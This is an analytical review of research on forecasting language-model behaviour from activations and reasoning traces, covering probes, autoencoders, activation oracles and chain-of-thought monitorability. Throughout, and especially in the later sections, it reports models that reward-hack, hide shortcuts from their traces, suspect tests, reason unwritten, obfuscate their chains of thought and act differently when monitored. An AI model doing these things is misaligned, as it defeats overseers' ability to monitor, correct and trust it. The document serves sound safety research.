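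This idea is promising for forecasting but still far from predicting misconduct, because it requires knowing how the model solves the task. The causal methods had no advantage on familiar exam questions, which covered many subjects and had little in common except their multiple-choice format. Nobody has a comparable list of the steps by which a model comes to deceive a user. Counterfactual simulation also requires control over the model and several extra runs, so it is better suited to checking an answer than to giving an early warning.

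Inputs can also shift gradually within one run. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) identifies a problem with fitting a probe to short prompts and then using it on long conversations. The direction that represented a property at the start may not represent it the same way fifty turns later.

### Turning activations into readable statements

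A forecaster has to choose what a probe will detect before fitting it. Three kinds of tool produce more open-ended descriptions of activations, which could reveal something nobody thought to look for.

**Sparse autoencoders** break an activation into a small number of parts. The method learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and approximates each activation as

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

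Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalizes using many directions at once, so nearly all the amounts a₁, a₂, a₃ are zero for any one activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this training doesn't require the directions to mean anything to people, although they often do. A person or another model has to name each direction afterward by finding what the texts that activate it most have in common.

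A label can correctly predict when a direction will be active but describe something that only accompanies what the direction represents, and then fail on new data. The dictionary can also lack the concept a forecaster needs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text had a direction for one of the resulting quirks, putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive behind the quirks.

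The best check on a label is to change the activation and see whether the output changes as the label implies. Šekrst and Geld describe an earlier experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced a feature labeled "Texas" with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Such experiments give strong evidence but take a lot of work for each prompt.

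**Activation oracles** are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made them by fine-tuning a copy of the target model. A prompt to the oracle contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and the researchers add the target's activations to the oracle's own at the placeholders. They trained each oracle on about a million examples, including questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about texts, and tasks that involved guessing the words before or after the activations.

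The oracles could recover some information that was absent from the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models that gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. Its answers were still usually wrong. The oracles had no training in expressing uncertainty, so they often gave an answer even when they had little evidence.

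Simple rewordings of the question also changed the scores of the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle produced a made-up explanation about how memorable a brand name was when it was asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks. This kind of mistake is hard to spot because a question can suggest an answer.

**Natural-language autoencoders** describe an activation without being asked anything specific. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two modified copies of the target model. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, gets only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. Training minimizes

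‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V(h) is the verbalizer's text and R turns it back into an activation. If the text leaves out something important, the reconstruction is worse. On three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Nothing in this formula requires readable English, so the researchers first train the verbalizer to write summaries and then penalize it for moving too far from that style.

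Some of the resulting descriptions predicted what the model would write. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" as a coming rhyme. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions to activations and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

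An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model began writing in it, and they almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

Activations gave less warning of other behavior. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions of its activations referred to deception only at the token where it gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

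### How far to trust the descriptions

Natural-language autoencoders often invent details. One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding with another method.

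More training does not necessarily reduce false claims in descriptions of activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of training on open models. Their descriptions became more useful for predicting behavior but also contained more unsupported details. Rewarding descriptions for distinguishing between whole distributions of possible activations kept them useful for prediction and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

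A reader can check a description's claims about the text against the text itself, but not its claims about the model's reasoning. Šekrst and Geld argue that accurate reconstruction doesn't verify those claims either, because it shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. A description could lead the reconstructor to the right activation and still be wrong about what that activation does, just as a library's shelf mark picks out a book without describing its contents.

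This matters for one of the tool's most important uses, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. According to Anthropic, the descriptions showed signs of such suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, and in under 1% of real conversations. Rates fell when researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that activations differ between tests and real use, but note that the difference could be a response to artificial wording rather than a belief about being tested. Either explanation gives a forecaster reason to doubt that test results will carry over to real use. The percentages themselves mean little, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if the description from any of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed suspicion.

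Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders share another weakness, called text inversion. Activations contain a lot of information about the text the model has just read, so a tool could reconstruct that text and answer from it, as any reader of the transcript could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this makes oracles hard to evaluate, because a correct answer doesn't show that the tool found anything beyond the text.

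There is good evidence that text inversion doesn't fully explain what verbalizers report. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same text to three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. The same verbalizer produced different answers for the three versions, which it could not have done from the text alone. This shows that the tools can find more than the text, but not that they typically do. Testing whether they help a forecaster who already has the transcript requires a direct comparison, such as the one in *Would this change your answer?*.

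### The cost of labels and the problem of access

Training a probe still requires sampling, because the labels come from running the model many times. For each combination of model and behavior, Kortukov and colleagues needed between 4 and 40 hours on one to four GPUs for the resampling, then seconds or minutes to fit the probe. The resampling is worthwhile if the probe will score many later runs, but not if the forecaster has only a few questions.

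Labeled examples are hardest to get for the behaviors that matter most. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, 100,000 runs will provide about ten examples, which is very few for fitting thousands of weights. A developer can produce more examples by instructing the model to misbehave or training it to, but the probe may then learn to detect the instruction or the training. If nobody has seen a behavior, there are no examples to train on. Tools that describe activations in words don't need labels for each behavior, but they are slower. A natural-language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The results can also depend on the layer. In their audit of the altered Claude Haiku 3.5, an autoencoder trained near the middle of the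 model detected the hidden motive, but those trained at a later layer did not.

Activations also come too late for some decisions. A company that runs an agent can use them to block a request before the model starts answering, or to stop a run that is going wrong. A regulator deciding whether to permit the agent would have to rely on activations from test runs.

Few outsiders can get activations from the strongest models. Kortukov and colleagues, He and Jiralerspong, and Huang and colleagues all used models with downloadable weights. Karvonen and colleagues included Claude Haiku 3.5, but co-authors at Anthropic ran those experiments. Anthropic has released its code for natural-language autoencoders and trained autoencoders for several open models. Jane Street's contest was unusual in giving outsiders activations.

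A developer could instead run probes on its own model and publish the scores alongside transcripts. Outsiders could then measure how well the scores predict the model's later actions without receiving the activations. They would still need to know what data the developer used to fit the probe, since a probe fitted to examples of completed misbehavior could give low scores until the model misbehaves.

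## Forecasting from the reasoning trace

A reasoning trace, unlike activations, is ordinary text, so a forecaster can read it as an explanation. For example, if a model wrote that it turned down a loan because of the applicant's debts, it will probably approve a similar applicant who has none. A forecaster can also train a program to find patterns in traces that go with particular behavior, whether or not those patterns make sense to a reader. Reading requires no training data, but it works only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. A trained program can work even when the text doesn't, but someone has to run the model many times to get the training data.

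### Testing whether an explanation predicts anything

The standard test of an explanation's predictive value is counterfactual simulatability. The idea predates chatbots, but *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply it to free-form explanations. In one example, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca and answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork.

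Language models then write follow-up questions that the explanation should help answer, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. People read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and infer how GPT-4 would answer each follow-up if it reasoned the same way. They skip any follow-up that the explanation doesn't settle. Finally, GPT-4 answers the follow-ups, and the explanation's precision is the share of GPT-4's answers that match what people inferred. The pork belly question counted as a mismatch because people inferred yes and GPT-4 answered no.

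On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Precision fell from 83% to 38% when Chen and colleagues made a model argue for the answer it had rejected, so the test can be used to separate good explanations from bad ones. But people could not judge which explanations to trust by how plausible they seemed, because the correlation between people's plausibility ratings and precision was only about 0.02.

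A precision of 80% isn't an uplift, because somebody who had seen only the question and the answer might have predicted the follow-ups just as well. Later studies therefore run the test twice. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two predictions as

ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′) and ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

where P is the forecaster, x the original input, y the model's answer, x′ the changed input and e the explanation. The uplift is the accuracy of the second prediction minus the accuracy of the first.

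### How much explanations help

Two studies from early 2026 measured this uplift and got quite different results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the more favorable results. It tested 18 models on yes-or-no judgments about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon quit, and on moral dilemmas in which a car must hit one group of people or another. The changed input was usually another real record from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. Five other models acted as forecasters.

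Explanations raised the five forecasters' average accuracy for each of the 18 models by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which removed 11% to 37% of the errors. Average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 74.0% to 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The gain depended heavily on the forecaster. The last two columns below show how often each forecaster predicted a change when the model's answer stayed the same.

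| Forecaster | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | False changes without | False changes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

The two best forecasters gained only about 5 points. All five forecasters expected answers to change more often than they did, and explanations reduced this error. A forecaster might have corrected some of it without any explanation, after seeing in a few dozen past cases how rarely the answers changed. So I would treat 5 points as the better guide to what a competent forecaster would gain on this kind of task, and a stronger one could gain less.

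To find out whether the gain came from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The borrowed explanations worked nearly as well, removing 28% to 33% of the errors, depending on the model family, compared with 30% to 36% for a model's own explanations. The difference appeared in all five families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that outsiders lack. But the difference is only about one percentage point of accuracy, and a model could have this advantage without observing its own reasoning, since the same weights produce both the explanation and the next answer. These results fit well with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' statements about themselves mostly reflect general knowledge.

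Between 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five forecasters to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that its principle was not to take active measures. When the women were ahead instead, it swerved into the men. Explanations were least useful on these dilemmas, where they removed only 6% of errors on average, compared with 43% for diabetes. They made forecasts of Gemma 3 12B's moral choices considerably worse.

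Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found much less benefit for human readers. They had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions on general knowledge, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Showing the explanations could therefore be worse than showing none, because people who feel sure of a forecast are less likely to check it.

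Hong and Roth also used two language models as forecasters. With the explanations, average accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. These gains overstate how much the forecasts improved, because the models could decline to guess and the scoring counted that as a wrong answer. In one typical comparison, the explanations mostly made GPT-4.1 more willing to guess. It guessed on 77% of questions without the explanation and 92% with it. Its overall accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 86% to 88%.

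The volunteers' notes suggest why the two studies differ. People did well when the explanation contained a rule they could apply directly to the follow-up, and badly when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. Mayne and colleagues' profiles have a handful of features, so an explanation that names the important ones covers most of what can change, whereas general-knowledge questions have no such short list. Open-ended prompts are probably harder still. *Would this change your answer?* found no uplift on them from two Qwen models' ordinary explanations.

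Random variation is another reason for caution. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a mismatch on one run doesn't prove that an explanation was wrong. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of this randomness for two models. A forecaster who always knew the most likely answer would have removed 78% of the errors for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Explanations removed about 35% for each model, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

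### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

Studies that compared reasoning traces with explanations written after the answer found that traces did not predict the model's behavior any better. This is surprising because a trace is in the context when the model produces its answer and can influence it, whereas a later explanation cannot.

Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in precision between step-by-step reasoning and explanations given after the fact. Hong and Roth found that explanations given after the fact produced very slightly larger gains for their machine forecasters than step-by-step reasoning did. Mayne and colleagues compared the Qwen 3 models' traces with their explanations to users. Both helped, but the explanations helped more at every model size. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the relevant points may have been harder to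 find in the traces. The researchers had also asked for the important features in the explanations but not in the traces.

This last comparison, between explanations given before and after the answer, doesn't cleanly separate the two, because the reasoning models Mayne and colleagues tested have their trace in context when they write either one. The explanation may therefore work partly as a summary of the trace. All three studies also used short questions that a model could often answer without much written reasoning. A trace may be more useful for forecasting on hard problems that a model can't solve without one, but these studies don't test that.

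### Training traces to be predictive

If traces predict poorly because training doesn't reward a model for making them predictive, a developer could add such a reward. Hase and Potts (2026) did this with gpt-oss-120b and several Qwen3 models in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

The training data came from pairs of questions. In the first setting, one question contained a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and the other was the same question without the hint. The target model answered both. A second model, the simulator, then received the question with the hint, along with the target's trace and answer, and predicted what the target would answer without the hint. If the prediction was right, the trace became a good example for training. If it was wrong, the target model rewrote the trace until the simulator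 predicted correctly, up to a limit of ten rewrites. Training made the good traces more likely and the misleading ones less likely, and the process ran for up to six rounds.

The training rewards the model for disclosing in its trace when a hint changed its answer, and for not attributing the answer to a hint that made no difference. It doesn't discourage the model from following hints. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and said they thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed and gave reasons unrelated to the user's opinion. After training, it first argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before training.

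In the second setting, a language model wrote more general related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different substance. Hase and Potts kept only the questions on which the target and the simulator gave different answers, so the simulator could not predict the target's answer by giving its own.

Training raised the simulator's score by 35 points for planted hints and by about 2 points for general questions. These figures use different scales. The second is ordinary accuracy, while the first is

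G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

The hints used in training changed gpt-oss-120b's answer about 35% of the time on one exam. A simulator that always predicted no influence would be about 65% accurate there but have a G-mean of zero. Before training, traces seldom mentioned the hint, so the G-mean started low and had plenty of room to rise. The best result was on a set of logic questions, where the simulator went from detecting 12% of influenced answers to detecting 87%, with a false alarm rate below 3%.

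Even so, most of the gap is probably real. With a planted hint, the trace has to convey only one fact, which the researchers know in advance, but to help with general questions it has to convey how the model would handle many questions that nobody has listed. Some of the 2-point gain didn't come from the traces. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that saw only the answers improved too, which means the model's answers had become easier to predict. On a broad knowledge exam, there was no improvement.

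Other tests also suggest that the models learned to disclose a particular kind of influence. The training carried over to new hints and new datasets, but not from hints to general questions. For hints against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect, the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favor of an answer. A forecaster could reasonably rely on such traces to detect an influence that the developer had trained the model to report, but not one that nobody had thought of.

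Prompting a model doesn't give the same benefit as training it. When Hase and Potts described the test to Qwen3-235B in its prompt, its score improved, but training beat the best prompt by 25 points. For gpt-oss-120b, more reasoning effort left the score roughly unchanged.

### Learning from traces without reading them

Levy and colleagues trained programs, which they call behavior forecasters, to predict from a single run how consistent the model's answer is across reruns and how much it depends on each segment of the prompt, such as one piece of evidence. Their approach does not require the trace to make sense as an explanation.

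Their main target model was OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. It checked claims against Wikipedia excerpts, solved artificial logic problems and answered mathematical word problems, some of which had no solution. The training labels came from running the model, with no human judgment involved. If c of n runs on a prompt gave a certain answer, the rerun label for each of those runs is

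(c − 1)/(n − 1)

which is the share of the other runs that agree with it. For the second task, the researchers deleted one segment at a time and ran the model ten more times. If the original answer appeared in a share p of the original runs and a share p′ of the runs without the segment, the label is

(p − p′)/p

with negative values set to zero. A segment whose removal cuts the answer's share from 90% to 30% therefore gets a label of 0.67.

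Each forecaster is a copy of the target model with a small additional network that outputs numbers between 0 and 1 instead of text. For reruns, this network uses the copy's activations from the prompt through the answer to produce one number. For the deletion task, Levy and colleagues repeat the prompt at the end of the run, because activations at the original prompt can't reflect the trace or answer that follows. They score each token in the repeated prompt and combine the scores within each segment. They then train the added network and the copied weights together, which took less than a day on four GPUs.

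They compared the forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs and estimated the same quantities without training on the task. The table gives Spearman correlations with the measured labels.

| Target model and forecast | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, reruns | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, deletions | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
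| Qwen3.5-2B, reruns | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, deletions | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |

The trained forecasters did better than the readers in every row and used less than a ten-thousandth of the readers' estimated computation. OLMo did badly when asked to read its own runs, with correlations of at most 0.16 for reruns and 0.23 for deletions.

But the overall figures hide large differences between tasks. For reruns on the Wikipedia claims, Claude scored slightly higher than OLMo's forecaster (0.607 against 0.580). The forecaster's advantage was largest on the logic problems, where it scored 0.627, compared with 0.245 for GPT-5.4 and 0.069 for Claude. On the math problems it scored only 0.140, and the readers scored close to zero.

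### A worked example

Suppose the target model checks a claim ten times and answers "supported" seven times, "refuted" twice and "not enough information" once. Each "supported" run gets a label of (7 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 0.67, each "refuted" run gets 1/9 = 0.11, and the remaining run gets 0. During training, the forecaster receives five of these runs, one at a time, and learns to output the label for each.

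Suppose the model answers "supported" on a new claim, and a rerun would agree 67% of the time. The forecaster sees only this one run and predicts 55%, for a squared error of about 0.01. Someone who reads the trace, finds the argument convincing and predicts 95% has a squared error of 0.08. Someone who instead reruns the model once, and predicts 100% if the answers agree and 0% if they don't, would have an average squared error of 0.22. It would take about 16 reruns to do as well as the forecaster.

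The forecasts in this example are invented. Levy and colleagues report only correlations, which don't show how far a forecaster's percentages are from the truth. The labels are also rough, since seven agreeing runs out of ten are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 93%. For now, such a forecaster seems better suited to choosing which answers a person should check than to giving probabilities people would rely on.

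### What the trace contributes

Levy and colleagues also trained versions of the OLMo forecaster with parts missing. The full version's scores differ slightly from those above because the researchers selected the trained model differently.

| Version of the forecaster | Reruns | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.568 | 0.723 |
| Without the trace (prompt and answer only) | 0.316 | 0.714 |
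| Prompt only | 0.348 | 0.567 |
| Random starting weights | 0.477 | 0.534 |
| Copied weights kept fixed, only the added network trained | 0.475 | 0.245 |

The trace is clearly valuable for predicting reruns, since removing it cuts the correlation by almost half. It adds almost nothing for deletions. Levy and colleagues' figures show a drop of only 0.009 there when the trace is removed, although they write that removing it hurts both tasks substantially. A forecaster who wants to know which evidence an answer depends on could apparently do nearly as well without the trace, given the prompt, the answer and enough training examples.

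The version with random starting weights had no earlier language training, yet it predicted reruns better than GPT-5.4 or Claude did by reading the traces. Much of the advantage on that task must therefore come from training on thousands of labeled runs. Some of what it learned may be simple, such as which kinds of problem tend to produce unstable answers.

That would help explain why the forecasters did poorly on new kinds of task. When Levy and colleagues trained forecasters on two datasets and tested them on the third, the rerun correlations were 0.24 for the Wikipedia claims, 0.12 for mathematics and 0.005 for logic. After further training on the third dataset, they rose to 0.54, 0.19 and 0.44. The deletion forecasts carried over better, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.65 before the further training. The researchers also trained the deletion forecaster further to predict whether a hint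 had changed the model's answer. It scored 0.80, while Claude scored 0.77 just by reading.

### What an outsider would need

An outsider who has only a trace cannot build one of these forecasters. The method starts from the target model's own weights, which developers of the strongest models don't release. It also needs labels, which take ten runs per prompt in the rerun task and 210 runs for a prompt with 20 segments in the deletion task.

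Levy and colleagues conclude that starting from the target's weights is necessary for strong performance. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because they compared those weights only with random ones. Work in which He and Jiralerspong successfully predicted one model's activations from another's suggests that a different pretrained model might do almost as well, but Levy and colleagues didn't test one.

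If a substitute does work, the main obstacle becomes getting the labels, and a developer could easily remove that obstacle. When a developer publishes only one trace per prompt, outsiders can only read it. If the developer published ten complete runs per prompt, outsiders could calculate the rerun labels themselves and train a forecaster on an open model.

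## What reasoning traces leave out, and whether they will stay informative

Even ten traces per prompt will help a forecaster only if they contain the right information. A trace may omit something that influenced the answer. The model may do part of its reasoning without writing it down, or training may have changed what it writes without changing what it does.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues described traces as a promising but fragile way to catch models that intend to misbehave, and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect monitorability. Researchers have since measured several ways traces can become less informative, and some recent results are discouraging.

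### Influences that go unmentioned

Researchers can find omissions by planting hints, as Hase and Potts did. If a hint changes the answer but the trace doesn't mention the hint, the trace has left out a cause of the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* uses this kind of test, which *Monitoring Monitorability* calls an intervention. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that frontier models' traces generally, but not always, reveal what a monitor needs, and that longer traces usually reveal more.

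How much an omission matters depends on the forecast. Suppose a remark about a professor's opinion leads a model to answer A, and the trace gives only other reasons. The omission hardly affects a forecast of a rerun of the same prompt, because the remark will still be there, but someone who relies on the trace to forecast the answer without the remark will probably get it wrong.

Models can omit such influences most of the time. On Hase and Potts's logic questions, traces revealed the influence for only 12% of the influenced answers before training. Misbehavior that takes several steps is probably easier to find in a trace, because the model has more reason to write out a plan than to mention a hint. But even this misbehavior may be getting harder to find in the newest models' traces. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's traces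 contain less incriminating information about its misbehavior than those of earlier models.

### Reasoning without writing

In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) compares a reasoning trace to the working a person jots down during a hard math problem. A person who can do more in their head writes down less, and the same may be true of models. A model's layers still limit how much it can do before it writes a token, but a better model may do more within that limit.

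The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a math problem models could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the hardest problems that earlier models could solve would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was about 40 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and problems in other fields might give a different ratio.

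OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces this ability partly to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a vast amount of text. Researchers measure how well a model has learned to do this by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)]

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining could do more reasoning without writing.

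draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of this correlation and asks all the leading labs to publish it for their own models. If the correlation holds, it is bad news for anyone who relies on traces, because lower perplexity is what pretraining is for. A developer can avoid penalizing a model's written reasoning, but can hardly avoid making the model better at predicting text.

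OpenAI also found that some architectural changes increase unwritten reasoning. One example is the looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. Each extra pass allows more reasoning steps that don't appear in the trace. According to draganover, GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses this design. Hashim quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the reports about Astra's architecture, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". If the architecture explains most of the jump from 6 minutes to 40, the next generation of models may not bring another jump of that size.

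A model that can reason without writing may still write down most of its reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested how much the written text affects the answer. They cut traces off at successive points, had the model continue from each point several times, and checked whether adding a passage changed the probability of reaching the trace's original answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only 15% of gpt-oss-20b's traces on ethical judgments contained such a passage, compared with 42% of gpt-oss-120b's traces on difficult science questions.

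In the other traces, the answer may have been largely determined before the model started writing, or the text may have changed it in steps too small for the test to detect. A forecaster doesn't need the trace if the prompt already determines the answer. This would help explain why Levy and colleagues' trained forecasters predicted the effects of deletions about as well without the trace.

### When training changes the text

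During one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted mentions of shortcuts in the traces would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though the traces had become a worse guide to it.

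A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Shortcuts often earn reward elsewhere in training, so the model may lose less reward if it keeps taking them and stops mentioning them. Google gave the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment for its frontier models. The 11.2% suggests that even without the mistaken penalty, a model may leave roughly one shortcut in nine unmentioned.

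*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that reasoning traces can become misleading even when training judges only the final output. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking traces as well. Because the output follows from the trace, a harmless-looking trace may also make a harmless-looking output more likely, in which case training reinforces both. The paper offers a remedy for each problem, and the two together gave better monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

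Leaving the trace alone also has a drawback, because nothing then keeps the model writing in ordinary English. Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI*, describes what Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found in traces from frontier models. Over training, words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" became much more common than they are in normal English. Schoen estimated that these words had roughly their usual meaning a third of the time and that their meaning was uncertain the rest of the time. In one trace, the phrase "disclaimer illusions" appeared in the middle of a math problem, unconnected to the surrounding text. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* also mentions illegible passages in GPT-5's traces, although it describes most current reasoning as understandable.

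A forecaster can see odd vocabulary in a trace but can't tell whether training penalized the trace's content, because a trace from a model that has learned to omit its shortcuts looks like one from a model that takes none. Developers who publish traces should therefore also disclose whether any part of training rewarded or penalized what the model wrote in them.

### Whether models can control what they write

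A model could also leave something out deliberately. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at this. The researchers took more than 13,000 tasks from existing benchmarks and added an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. They defined controllability as the share of traces that followed the instruction. Among the 13 reasoning models they tested, frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The underlying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, gives the example of solving a genetics problem without writing "chromosome" in the trace. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions of this kind 5% of the time.

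The models often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them the trace was monitored raised the scores only slightly. Larger models controlled their traces somewhat better, but longer reasoning made control harder. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, also seemed to help keep traces trustworthy, since one small model's controllability fell by a factor of more than ten while it trained on math problems. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

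OpenAI's November study gives less reason for optimism. It tracks two proxies for how well people can monitor a model through its trace. The first is how much the model can do without writing, which lower perplexity and some architecture changes increased. The second is how well the model can control what it writes, which reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase. OpenAI expects traces to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

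The two studies seem to disagree about reinforcement learning, but both may be right if its effect depends on what it rewards. Training only on math doesn't reward a model for obeying instructions about its trace, whereas commercial models train on many kinds of task, some of which reward following instructions closely. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, discuss why newer Claude models had lower controllability than older ones. One hypothesis is that the newer models had more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Another is that training had put direct pressure on the traces of older models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can make traces more informative, though less so on harder tasks.

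OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies. The first measures what a model can do when it isn't allowed to write, but in normal use a model may write even when it doesn't need to. The second measures whether a model obeys a user's instruction about its trace. OpenAI acknowledged in March that a better test would check whether a model that already had bad aims could hide them, and that its instructions covered only a few kinds of control. A model that can't avoid writing "chromosome" might still be able to leave out a motive, since it may never need to write the motive down.

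AISI's results from December 2026 are consistent with OpenAI's November study. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when told to, although 凤凰网科技 reports that they struggled to keep this up in traces of tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use, without explicit instructions. It also found that recent models more often went undetected by a monitor that saw only their actions, and that models sometimes behaved differently when they were being monitored.

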